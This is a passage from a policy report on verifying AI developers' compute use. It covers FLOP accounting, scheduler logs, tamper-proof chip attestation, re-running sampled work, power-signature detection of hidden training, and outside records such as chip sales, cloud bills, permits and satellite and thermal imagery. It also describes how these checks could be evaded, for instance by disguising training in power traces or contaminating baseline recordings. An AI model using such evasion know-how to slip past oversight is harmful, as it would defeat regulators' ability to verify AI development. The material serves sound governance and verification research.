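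*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) set out an early version of this accounting. Chips would occasionally log evidence of the weights they were training. Inspectors would compare this evidence with the developer's training records and re-run parts of the training as a check. Baker and colleagues later worked out several ways to do the accounting with sensors outside the chips.

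### The balance step by step

The work done is the number of chips times their peak speed, times utilisation, times the running time. Utilisation is the average share of peak speed that the chips achieve. Suppose a developer has 500,000 H100-equivalents with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second each, and runs them at 40% utilisation for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds:

500,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP

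The overseer then subtracts everything the developer has declared. With invented figures for the declared work, the balance might look like this:

| Item | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Estimated work by all the chips | 15.6 × 10^26 |
| Declared training runs | 5.0 × 10^26 |
| Declared experiments | 3.5 × 10^26 |
| Declared service to users | 5.5 × 10^26 |
| Unexplained | 1.6 × 10^26 |

The unexplained part is large enough for a training run above the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. But it would disappear if the chips had averaged 36% utilisation instead of 40%. An error of five percentage points in utilisation changes the total by about 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP, which is more than a run at the threshold. To notice an undisclosed run of 10^26 FLOP, the overseer would have to know average utilisation to within about 2.6 percentage points.

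Baker and colleagues put utilisation anywhere from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the type of work, the hardware and the engineering. Chips also repeat some calculations during training because that can be quicker than fetching stored results, so they perform more operations than the model needs. An overseer who confuses the number of operations performed with the number needed will wrongly conclude that some computing power is unaccounted for.

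Peak speed is uncertain too, because it depends on how precisely the chip stores numbers. Nvidia's published peak for the A100, an older AI chip, is 312 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion with 8-bit numbers.

The declared uses also need checking, since a developer could exaggerate them to cover computing power it hasn't accounted for. Customers' bills are one way to check the amount declared for serving users. A model with 200 billion weights needs about 4 × 10^11 operations to write a token, so a declared 5.5 × 10^26 FLOP should produce about 1.4 × 10^15 tokens. If the company billed for only half that many, it would have to explain who used the rest.

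A cautious overseer can also create false alarms. A developer could hide work by running its declared training more efficiently than the overseer assumes, so the overseer might assume 50% utilisation, which Baker and colleagues say is already common. An honest developer that achieved only 35% would then seem to have 30% of its chip time unexplained. Baker and colleagues suggest estimating what utilisation the developer can achieve in practice and, if necessary, helping the developer reach it.

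### The comparison with nuclear material

Nuclear inspectors have used a similar balance for decades. They take the amount of material at the start of a period, add what arrived, subtract what left, and compare the result with a physical count at the end. The difference, called "material unaccounted for", is rarely zero even when no one has diverted any material, because instruments are imperfect and some material sticks to pipes or ends up in waste.

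Large nuclear reprocessing plants have the same problem as large computing fleets. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats about 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough to make a bomb possible. It expects a measurement error of about 1% at plants that separate plutonium from used fuel. At a plant handling 8 tonnes a year, 1% is 80 kilograms, ten times the agency's 8-kilogram threshold. In 2003 Japanese officials disclosed a shortfall of 206 kilograms built up over 25 years at the Tokai plant. They later attributed most of it to waste, radioactive decay and overestimates of what the fuel had contained.

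Inspectors therefore supplement the balance with seals and cameras, and at some plants they draw up balances more often. An AI overseer could draw up a weekly balance for each building. A project that took over one building for two weeks might then stand out, even if it was too small to notice in the company's quarterly total.

Computing is harder to account for than plutonium in one respect, because an inspector can reweigh plutonium but cannot recount operations that chips have already performed. The overseer has to rely on whatever evidence remains, such as logs, power readings and saved files.

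### Why a withheld checkpoint doesn't show

Suppose the developer also fine-tunes a model with 10^24 FLOP and does not declare the resulting variant. That is about 0.06% of the quarter's work, so an error of 0.03 percentage points in the utilisation figure would conceal it. The whole fleet could do the fine-tuning in under an hour and a half, or 1,000 of the chips could do it in about a month.

A withheld checkpoint is even harder to find. Saving one takes almost no computing, so even a perfect account of the developer's computing would not reveal it. Computing totals can expose a large secret project, but not an extra copy of a model or a variant that took little computing to make.

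Cankaya reaches a similar conclusion about treaties, arguing that total training FLOP, or the split between training and use, would not be enough to detect covert development. Cankaya wants evidence that identifies each computation. One of Cankaya's example rules would require developers to register every checkpoint with an independent body by sending it a hash, a short code computed from a file. Changing the file changes the code, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the code. A developer could still fail to register a checkpoint, but the omission would be easy to prove if the model turned up later.

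### Job logs and signed records

The simplest improvement is to count time instead of operations. In the example, 500,000 chips running for 90 days provide 1.08 billion chip-hours, a total that doesn't depend on utilisation. A hidden run of 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation would take up 69 million of them, or 6.4%. If the developer has to account for every chip-hour, including idle time and repairs, it can't delete a large job without leaving a gap.

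Most of the records needed to account for a developer's computing power already exist. Large computing clusters use scheduling software, such as the open-source program Slurm, to assign jobs to machines. This software can record who submitted a job, when it ran and which machines it used. A regulator with the power to demand documents could ask for these logs today. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes a similar registry of chip activity, which a data centre would use to show that it had too few chip-hours left over for a violation.

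Because the developer controls the software, it could label a secret training job as routine testing, and the logged hours would still add up to the correct total. Power meters could show whether machines that the log lists as idle were idle, but detecting a false description of what a busy machine was doing would require a different check.

Chips could produce records that are harder to falsify. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne et al., 2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that can see the data and instructions going in and out. This processor would sign statements about the chip's work with a secret key, which the enclosure would erase if anyone tried to open it. Records from many chips could support a statement such as "this model was trained with less than X FLOP" without revealing the exact number.

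This is still a proposal. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early ones to compromise on security. Every large training run is spread over several chips, and Petrie and colleagues noted in April 2025 that Nvidia's confidential computing features, which encrypt work on a chip and can verify some facts about it, did not yet cover such jobs.

### Re-running a sample of the work

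To check a log entry, an auditor can repeat part of the job. For training, the auditor resumes from one checkpoint with the declared code and data and sees whether the result matches the next checkpoint. For a model in use, the auditor asks the declared model the same question and compares the answers. This tests whether the declared work happened, which neither a log nor a power meter can establish. Baker and colleagues warn that malicious code could load answers prepared in advance, so the auditor must also examine the code and data.

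Repeating a computation exactly is hard because chips round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits and eventually a word of the answer. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) reports that many fast systems already give identical results when the hardware, software and grouping of requests are the same. It also cites DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that has published software for exact repetition in a large commercial model, reportedly with little loss of speed.

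Even inexact repetition is useful. Rinberg and colleagues, cited by Cankaya and colleagues, used it in an experiment to check the answers of a 30-billion-weight model. The checks reduced the amount of information a dishonest operator could hide in the answers by more than 99.5%, with a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000.

Re-running could also catch a small undeclared variant that people are using, which totals would miss. If staff used a version without safeguards and the developer attributed its answers to the declared model, a repeat with the declared model would often produce different text. If one answer in 1,000 came from the hidden version, the auditor would need about 3,000 random repeats to have a good chance of catching it, as with false labels in a job log, and perhaps more, because closely related models sometimes give the same answer. The method also requires a complete record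 of staff use, and it can't detect a checkpoint that nobody runs.

The parts of this method exist, but nobody appears to have tested the whole system at a leading developer. A domestic auditor could start by choosing a few dozen jobs from the log and watching the company's engineers rerun them.

### Measuring work from electricity use

A power meter is a poor substitute for the utilisation estimate, because the same amount of electricity could cover very different amounts of computation. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) ran the same type of calculation on Nvidia A100 chips with different number formats, data values and data locations. The energy per operation varied about 25-fold, from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule).

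They expressed the uncertainty as a share of the work the chip could do at full speed in the declared number format. An overseer who knew only the energy used and that format could miss hidden work of up to 1.16 times this amount. The figure can exceed one because hidden work may use a faster format. This limit is deliberately pessimistic, but they also compared honest runs with dishonest ones that used the same energy. In one pair, the dishonest run hid work equal to 0.41 times the chip's capacity.

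If the overseer re-ran the declared work to measure its energy use and knew the chip's clock speed, the limit would fall to 0.34. Further assumptions about the hidden work and the chip's idle power would lower it to 0.059. But no method for independently observing the clock speed is ready, and without the clock speed the limit stays near 1.

Even 0.059 may not be precise enough. The 500,000 chips in the example could do 3.9 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days at full speed, and 5.9% of that is 2.3 × 10^26, enough for two runs at the American threshold. This comparison is rough because Kimpson and colleagues studied individual chips of one type and don't extend the calculation to a whole facility.

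### Recognising training from its power pattern

Power readings are better at showing what kind of work a chip is doing. Training repeatedly updates a model's weights, so it draws current in a different pattern than answering users does. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces, covering 17 language models and 25 other programs. Their classifier distinguished between training, use and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data.

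*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested four ways of disguising training. For three of them, a detector trained only on the other disguises caught at least 99% of cases. Detection of the fourth fell to between 48% and 88%, but rose to at least 98% with a second test that looked for individual weight updates.

Rahman and Tajdari's *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) used readings from the chips' own sensors, which need no extra equipment. Their classifier reached 98% accuracy across nine types of chip, but detection fell to 43% against one method of disguising training, Kimpson reports. The operator also controls these readings and might falsify them.

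Kimpson's own experiment used the declared work as a baseline. Inspectors would record a chip's electrical current while it did only permitted work, and later look for anything different. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 chip running a small model with 168 million weights. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the periods containing training, including training disguised in five ways that were new to the detector. In continuous monitoring, it found all 188 hidden training episodes, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

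These results are impressive, but they would be hard to reproduce across a data centre. If each of 500,000 chips had its own monitor with the same false-alarm rate, inspectors would get about 57,000 false alarms an hour and would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for patterns across many chips. An alarm also shows only that the work was undeclared, since ordinary non-AI programs set it off almost continuously.

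The original recordings used to set the alarm threshold are another weak point. When Kimpson mixed training into about 5% of them, the detector completely missed one kind of hidden training and gave no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would need to supervise the recordings, spread them over several days, and occasionally run known training to check that the alarm works.

Metering a whole building's power would be cheaper than putting a probe on every chip. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for the rhythm in power use that large training runs produce as thousands of chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second. In simulations, their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training at a 1% false-alarm rate. The best of eight disguises hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but over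 a full day the method caught at least 87% of runs disguised this way. In small training tests, that disguise raised the computing needed to reach the same result by 93% to 267%.

Those power readings came from simulations, in which the training run the method had to detect accounted for 90% of the AI workload's peak power. A developer that openly trains several large models would have the same rhythm in its power supply every day, and the overseer would need to work out whether one of the runs was undeclared. The method is better suited to a building that the developer says it uses only to serve customers.

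Limiting network traffic could also help with such buildings. Chips that train a model together exchange huge amounts of data, while answers to users are small. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests dividing the machines into groups of perhaps 128 chips and tightly limiting the data that can enter or leave each group. This would severely slow a large training run but have little effect on ordinary text use. According to the paper, the limit should require only minor changes to existing technology. New training methods that exchange less data could make it less effective.

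### Fingerprinting the data that enters and leaves

Cankaya and colleagues propose putting a device on every connection between a data centre and the outside world. The device would compute hashes of all the traffic and send only the hashes to the overseer, while the developer stored the original data. Months later, the overseer could pick some hashes at random and demand the data behind them. A secure machine would check that the data matched the hashes and then re-run the work that supposedly produced it.

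The device would make it hard to get a secret model or its answers out of the building without leaving a record, though it wouldn't stop anyone from training the model there. This may be enough to detect an undeclared internal deployment, since staff usually sit somewhere else and their questions and the model's answers would cross the monitored connection.

The team hasn't built the device. They expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, and think the design could work for more than 100,000 chips. The largest remaining leak is information hidden in ordinary-looking AI answers. They calculate that a fully used cluster of 200,000 chips could leak 40 megabits a second this way, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Re-running the computations exactly would prevent most of this leakage. The design also relies on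 data having no other way out, so guards or cameras would have to watch for hidden connections.

### Objections from developers

Cost is likely to be the first objection. Cankaya thinks that monitoring equipment should cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. At an assumed price of $30,000 a chip, 1% of the example fleet would be $150 million. To limit the cost, an overseer could start with logs and building meters, and add closer monitoring only where the balance left a large gap. Baker and colleagues note that a few standard meters may be enough to measure a whole data centre, while precise readings from each chip could require thousands of devices and changes to the servers.

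Re-running work can also expose confidential material, including model weights, training data, customers' conversations and research plans. Hashes solve part of this problem because the data stays in the building. Cankaya would do the re-running there too, on at least three separate machines trusted by the developer, the overseer and a third party. The machines would release a result only if they all agreed. Cankaya concedes that even a few leaked bits could matter. A domestic regulator could more simply have auditors read the records on the company's premises, as Illinois lets companies require.

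A third difficulty is that the chips themselves may be insecure. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer could sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, with no extra parts for an inspector to find. Cankaya therefore advises against trying to build complex chips that two rival states would both trust. One alternative is to have an untrusted chip repeat a calculation without giving it the developer's claimed answer, so it can't copy that answer. A domestic regulator has less to fear if the developer buys its chips from an independent company, though some developers, including Google, design their own.

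The most practical objection is that honest research records are messy. Engineers abandon experiments, restart failed jobs and lend each other machines. Cankaya and colleagues cite Meta's training of Llama 3, which had 419 interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 chips, or almost eight a day. After an interruption, the company may have to repeat all the work since the last checkpoint. An overseer who required the accounts to balance perfectly would therefore accuse every developer.

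The overseer can allow for this by treating failures and idle time as normal entries and agreeing on a margin of error in advance. But in the example, experiments account for 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, so a developer could disguise a secret run of 10^26 FLOP as a long series of unremarkable tests. An auditor should sample experiments most heavily and ask to see what each one produced and who used the result.

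## Checking declarations against chip, cloud, power and satellite records

A developer writes its own job logs and list of computers. To look for computers that the developer left out, an overseer can compare its declaration with records written by other people, such as suppliers' invoices, electricity bills and building permits.

### Why outside records work in tax

Tax authorities have made this kind of comparison for decades. In *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) measured how well it works in Denmark, where employers and banks report most people's income directly to the tax authority. The authority thoroughly audited a random half of the study's more than 40,000 taxpayers and did not audit the rest.

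*Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* (NBER, 2010) reports that people evaded tax on about 0.3% of the income reported by a third party, compared with roughly 40% of the income that only the taxpayer reported. Self-reported income made up about 5% of all income but 87% of the evasion detected. The true rate for self-reported income was probably higher, since auditors can miss cash that leaves no paper trail.

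The study randomised the audits but not the third-party reporting, so part of the difference could reflect the kinds of people who earn each type of income. A second experiment the following year helps with this problem. The authority sent randomly chosen people letters threatening an audit. The letters raised the income that people reported themselves but had no effect on income reported by third parties, presumably because people were hiding so little of it.

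An employer reports wages directly to the tax authority, and has its own reason to do so because it deducts them as a cost. A company that sells chips to a developer is in a similar position, but none of the four AI laws described earlier requires chip sellers, cloud companies or utilities to report a developer's purchases. The European Commission's power to demand information under Article 91 covers the company that provides the model, not its suppliers.

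| Record | Who holds it | What it reveals | What it misses | Can an overseer get it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | Chip designers, server makers, distributors | How many chips a company bought | Where the chips are; smuggled or resold chips | Public estimates exist; invoices need consent or a legal order |
| Cloud contracts and bills | Cloud companies | Who pays, for how many chips and hours | Which model the customer trains; who is behind a front company | Confidential, but the developer can consent |
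| Grid connections and electricity use | Utilities and grid operators | How much power a site can draw, and does draw | Power generated on site; what the power is for | Some connections are public; meter data usually needs consent or a legal order |
| Building and air permits | Local and state governments | Address, owner, planned buildings, generators | Changed plans; equipment installed without a permit | Often online, depending on the place |
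| Satellite, aerial and thermal images | Image companies, or anyone who hires a plane or drone | Buildings, cooling equipment, turbines, heat | Everything indoors; most small sites | Yes, by paying for them |

### Chip sales and ownership

A few companies buy most of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025.

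Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data to estimate how many chips could be hidden. Of 20.2 million H100-equivalents worldwide, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to particular companies. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming the owners, and the remaining 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of this remainder, leaving around a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. That limit isn't very reassuring, because a million H100-equivalents at 40% utilisation could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about three days.

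Epoch AI doesn't have Nvidia's invoices, so its *Methodology* for chip ownership starts from Nvidia's statements that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue. It divides that half among the companies using analysts' estimates, then checks the result against what each company spends on equipment and buildings. For example, analysts had put Meta's share of the revenue at about 11%. At that share, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's spending in 2025. That seemed wrong for a company rapidly expanding its AI work, so Epoch AI raised the figure to about 13%. Two percentage points of Nvidia's roughly $200 billion in data-centre revenue that year is $4 billion, or more than 130,000 chips at an assumed $30,000 each, so an error of that size could conceal a very large cluster.

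The estimate for xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which SpaceX has since acquired, has a different weakness. Epoch AI estimates how many chips xAI owns from the capacity of its known data centres, so comparing the chip count with that capacity cannot reveal an undiscovered data centre.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves out chips smuggled into China. It counts a chip when the seller records the revenue, which may be weeks or months before anyone switches the chip on. An overseer comparing sales with declared computers would have to allow for this delay.

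Actual invoices would make the comparison far more precise. Suppose a developer declares 400,000 H100-equivalents, but its suppliers' invoices add up to 460,000. At 40% utilisation, the undeclared 60,000 could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 48 days. The developer may have an innocent explanation, such as storage or resale, but it would have to name the warehouse or the buyer so that the overseer could check.

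A registry that tracked every chip would go further. Seven of the eight proposals for AI agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include a registry of chip locations. In the version they describe, inspectors would follow each new chip from the factory, through testing and packaging, to a monitored building. They consider this feasible because few companies are involved. TSMC makes almost all advanced chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory those chips need, and ASML alone makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. The registry would still depend mostly on owners' declarations for the millions of chips already sold.

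The Chip Security Act, a US bill introduced in May 2025, would require a way to verify the location of advanced chips sold abroad. It is aimed at smuggling, so it would not track chips that an American developer buys for use in the United States.

### Cloud contracts and customer checks

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), they rent it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. A cloud company's bill records how many chips the developer paid for and for how long, and the developer can't edit it. An overseer could require the developer to let each cloud company confirm the totals directly, just as a financial auditor asks a client's bank to confirm the account balance.

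Cloud companies can have a financial interest in the developers whose declarations they confirm. Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. Still, a false confirmation would require a second large company to join the deception and falsify its own accounts.

Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab mostly use chips that their parent companies own, so outsiders record less of their activity, as with the self-employed taxpayers in Denmark. The best outside records for these developers are records of their purchases. Google, for instance, pays Broadcom for the chips that Google designs. Competitors also hold some useful records, since SpaceX now rents computing power to Anthropic and Google.

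"Know your customer" rules would make cloud companies verify who is renting their chips, as banks verify who is opening an account. Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include them. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers, though not their American ones, and to report any foreign customers who trained large models capable of aiding cyberattacks. The department had not finalised the rule when the administration changed a year later.

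A check for undeclared projects would have to look beyond the name on the contract. A developer could rent chips through a contractor or a newly created company with a real address and bank account, so the cloud company would need to find out who controls that customer and where its money comes from. A developer could also rent a modest number of chips from each of several providers, so someone would have to add up its rentals across all of them. That search would have to be wide. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says there are at least dozens of smaller AI cloud companies besides the well-known ones.

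### Grid connections and electricity use

A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts (MW) day and night, which its utility can see on the meter. But many other customers use power in the same way, so a meter reading alone can't distinguish an AI cluster from a cryptocurrency mine. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide. The United States also has 137 known cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, as well as smelters, paper mills and chemical plants that run around the clock. Parshall's random inspections, described earlier, use electricity consumption to choose which sites to visit, and that is probably the best use for it.

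Smaller clusters are even harder to detect. A cluster of 100 H100s draws about 100 kilowatts, which is ordinary for a mid-sized business with refrigerators or telephone equipment.

Developers can also generate their own power. When xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, began operating in the summer of 2024, it had a reported capacity of 150 MW but a grid connection of only 8 MW, according to Data Center Dynamics. xAI used gas turbines for additional power before the connection grew to 150 MW that November. An overseer who relied on the grid connection during that period would have underestimated the site's capacity by a factor of almost 19.

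Some information about grid connections is public. In July 2024, the Memphis utility published a satellite image marking an 8 MW substation that served xAI's site and the location of a future 150 MW one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* identified a third substation in a later image and estimated from its size that it could also supply about 150 MW. This agreed with the utility's announcement that xAI had requested another 150 MW.

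### Finding data centres with permits and images

Epoch AI also maps data centres. Its *Methodology* for this work describes how it found several Amazon buildings in Mississippi. After a news report mentioned data centres in Madison County, the researchers searched satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land, found large buildings there, and recognised the design from an Amazon site in Indiana.

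Once analysts have a location, they look for the equipment that distinguishes a data centre from a warehouse: cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. They then estimate how much power the computers use from the number, type and size of the cooling units, because nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat.

A count of seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, gave an estimated cooling capacity of 210.5 MW for one building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska. A permit document gave the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW by the usual industry rule.

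Most estimates are less accurate than this one. Epoch AI expects a power estimate to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80% of the time. Mistaking the type of cooling can cause much larger errors. The researchers first calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin, an unrealistic figure for a building of its size, because they had mistaken its air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Amazon's standard data centres can hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious cooling fans outside.

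Permits help correct these mistakes. Data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel backup generators, and the application often includes the address, owner, blueprints and number of buildings planned. But plans change after the company applies, and some local governments don't put permits online.

Epoch AI's coverage has grown quickly. In November 2025 its map included about 15% of the world's AI computing power, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Epoch AI's analysis of the largest data centres puts the share at 26% by 31 March 2026, or 5.2 million of 20.2 million H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten give the share as 15% of 20.2 million, which combines the older percentage with the newer total. The latest estimate, for 3 December 2026, is 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Epoch AI reports that in late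 November the map covered 99 sites, whose computers could draw a combined 15.7 gigawatts.

The computing power missing from the map isn't necessarily hidden. Epoch AI gives priority to the largest sites, mostly includes those that opened in 2024 or later, and began with the United States, so most of the world's smaller and older data centres haven't been added yet. An overseer who finds an unlisted site therefore can't tell from the map alone whether it is a secret cluster or one the researchers hadn't reached.

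### How small a site can be

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellite images reliably reveal data centres above about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents, when nobody is trying to hide them. They base that limit on a single test, in which the researcher Joshua Clymer used software to recognise data centres in satellite images. The software found every data centre above 10 MW in the sample but missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Four is a small sample, and a government with better images might be able to detect smaller data centres.

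Larger data centres are easier to spot because of their cooling equipment. A 10 MW data centre can fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs large cooling towers or chillers. Only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of them beside such a small building stands out. A cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents has cooling units that look like those on a hospital or supermarket. A cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

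A site of about 10,000 H100-equivalents is just small enough to escape notice. At 40% utilisation, it would need about 290 days to reach the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but only 29 days to reach the EU's.

Koopmanschap and Barten don't rule out a deliberately hidden cluster as large as 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. The owner might put the computers underground or inside an existing factory and generate the power on site.

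### Announcements and images at Ajman

Satellite images are better suited to checking what a company says about a known site. The Federation of American Scientists compared images of a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with announcements by its builder, Khazna.

| Date | What Khazna announced | What the images showed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Construction had begun, and the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025 | Disturbed ground and the outline of the site, as announced |
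| April 2025 | The steel structures were complete; the first phase would be finished in December 2026 | Foundations still unfinished on 3 April, with work on them continuing in May and June |
| August 2025 | – | Steel structures close to complete |
| November 2025 | – | Roof well advanced |

The federation acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". But the building was still under construction after the first opening date, so that date was clearly too optimistic.

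Khazna was exaggerating its progress, probably for publicity, whereas a developer hiding a project would understate it. The same comparison works in both cases, provided that the overseer knows which site to look at. The federation considers ordinary satellite images poorly suited to finding data centres whose locations are unknown, or to tracking activity inside them after construction. Recent high-resolution images can also cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars each.

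### xAI's gas turbines in Memphis and Mississippi

Data Center Dynamics reports that in August 2024 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal advocacy group, said it believed xAI was running 18 gas turbines in Memphis without a permit. Aerial images the group obtained in March 2025 showed 35 turbines, according to the NAACP, a civil rights organisation.

The number of turbines on the site didn't show how many were running. The city's mayor said only 15 were in use. Thermal images then showed that 33 were hot, according to the software developer and blogger Willison. He also quotes xAI's side as arguing that temporary sources of pollution can stay for up to 364 days without a permit.

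Accounts differ on what xAI was allowed to install. The Federation of American Scientists writes that the company was offered permits for 15 temporary turbines in 2024, while the NAACP says it had no permits. The argument that xAI didn't need permits fits the NAACP's account better.

The county health department approved permits for 15 turbines in July 2025. *xAI data center gets air permit to run 15 turbines* reports that thermal images from 1 July had shown 24 on the site. xAI removed the extra turbines after public complaints, and the federation counted 12 in a satellite image from 19 October. A lawyer at the Southern Environmental Law Center says in Floodlight's *A different set of rules* that the health department never acted to stop the unpermitted turbines.

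By then xAI was installing turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, to power a second data centre, Colossus 2. A legal notice from the environmental law group Earthjustice dates the first turbine to 1 August 2025. The Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *xAI operated dozens of unpermitted gas turbines in vulnerable communities* describes 27 turbines, still on their delivery trailers, with a combined capacity of nearly 500 MW. In January 2026 the federal Environmental Protection Agency repeated that such turbines need a state permit before they run. DroneXL (2026) reports that the news organisation Floodlight then used a thermal drone to confirm that more than a dozen were still active.

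Neither the state nor the federal agency had stopped xAI's turbines by April, and the NAACP sued the company. The US Justice Department tried to end the lawsuit, including by filing a claim against the NAACP, according to Moltzen's *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (2026). A judge rejected the department's attempt, according to Earthjustice's *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026). On 30 October, Judge Debra Brown also refused xAI's request to dismiss the case, Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) reports. She found that the turbines were not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's rules, but did not decide whether xAI had broken the law.

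Private groups counted the running turbines without entering either site or seeing any company records, but getting officials to act took much longer. The groups also knew where to look, since xAI had publicised Colossus and the turbines stood outdoors. Thermal images may soon take less effort to get, because groups would not need to hire a plane. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the company SatVu launched a satellite in March 2026 that can record heat at a resolution of up to 3.5 metres, which is enough to show warm roofs and chillers.

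### From buildings to models

Even a precise estimate of a data centre's size may not reveal who uses it. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* uses images and a permit document to estimate the site's capacity at 199,000 H100-equivalents and 237 MW, but labels its suggestion that Google DeepMind uses the site "speculative". Epoch AI's data lists three users of Colossus 2: SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), Anthropic and the coding company Cursor. An overseer could not work out how many chips Anthropic was renting there by counting the site's cooling fans.

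Estimates of compute use are very uncertain even for the best-known developers. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic was using 1.19 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, with a 90% confidence interval from 842,000 to 1.72 million. For OpenAI, which has published its total power capacity, the interval is still 1.25 million to 2.19 million. A training run of 10^26 FLOP spread over 90 days needs about 32,000 H100-equivalents, so Anthropic's interval is wide enough to fit more than 25 such runs at once. Bills from Anthropic's cloud providers would remove most of this uncertainty.

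If a developer uses declared computers for a secret project, these records change little, if at all. The developer buys no extra chips and needs no new permit, and its cloud bill is the same whichever model it trains. Electricity use might rise slightly if the chips would otherwise have been idle. Finding such a project requires the compute accounting described earlier, though suppliers' records can still give the overseer an independent count of the developer's chips.

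## What field studies show about unannounced inspections

If a developer runs a secret project on declared computers, most of the evidence is inside the company, in its storage systems, job schedules and staff accounts. An overseer could inspect these, but a developer that knew the date could remove the evidence beforehand. Nobody appears to have run a trial of surprise inspections at an AI developer, but researchers have studied how cities, factories and drug makers behave when they know an inspector is coming.

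### Pollution on unmonitored days

To save money, the US Environmental Protection Agency lets many air-quality stations measure soot and dust only every sixth day, and it publishes the calendar in advance. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite readings to examine pollution on the other five days. The study covered 1,193 sites in 563 counties from 2001 to 2013.

Pollution was on average 1.6% higher on unmonitored days. The gap exceeded 7% when a county's reading for the previous month had been above the annual legal limit, and it disappeared when recent air had been clean. Few influences on air quality other than the monitoring schedule follow a six-day cycle, so the gap is hard to explain any other way. Zou found no gap at sites that measured every day, and at 490 sites where monitoring ended, the gap closed afterwards.

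Local governments seem to have contributed to the gap, since the penalties for dirty air fall on whole counties. On monitored days, they were 10% more likely to issue a public air warning, which asks people to drive less and save energy. But that increase accounts for only about 100 of 6,232 warnings, and Zou couldn't tell from the data which factories or officials caused the rest of the gap. The satellite also took readings only once a day, in the morning.

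The average response was only 1.6%, but it was concentrated in the places and months where a bad reading would have had serious consequences. Similarly, a developer with an undeclared model would have the most reason to prepare for a visit, so an average across all developers would understate how much that developer prepares.

More frequent checks may help. At stations that measured every third day, the gap was below 0.3% and statistically indistinguishable from zero, though Zou found signs of avoidance at some of these stations too.

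### Drug plants and food factories

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally inspects American drug plants without warning, but it has often given foreign plants up to 12 weeks' notice. Fortune (2024) reports that the agency announced nearly 90% of its foreign inspections in advance in fiscal year 2023. From January 2014 to August 2015, the agency tried cutting the notice it gave plants in India to one business day or less.

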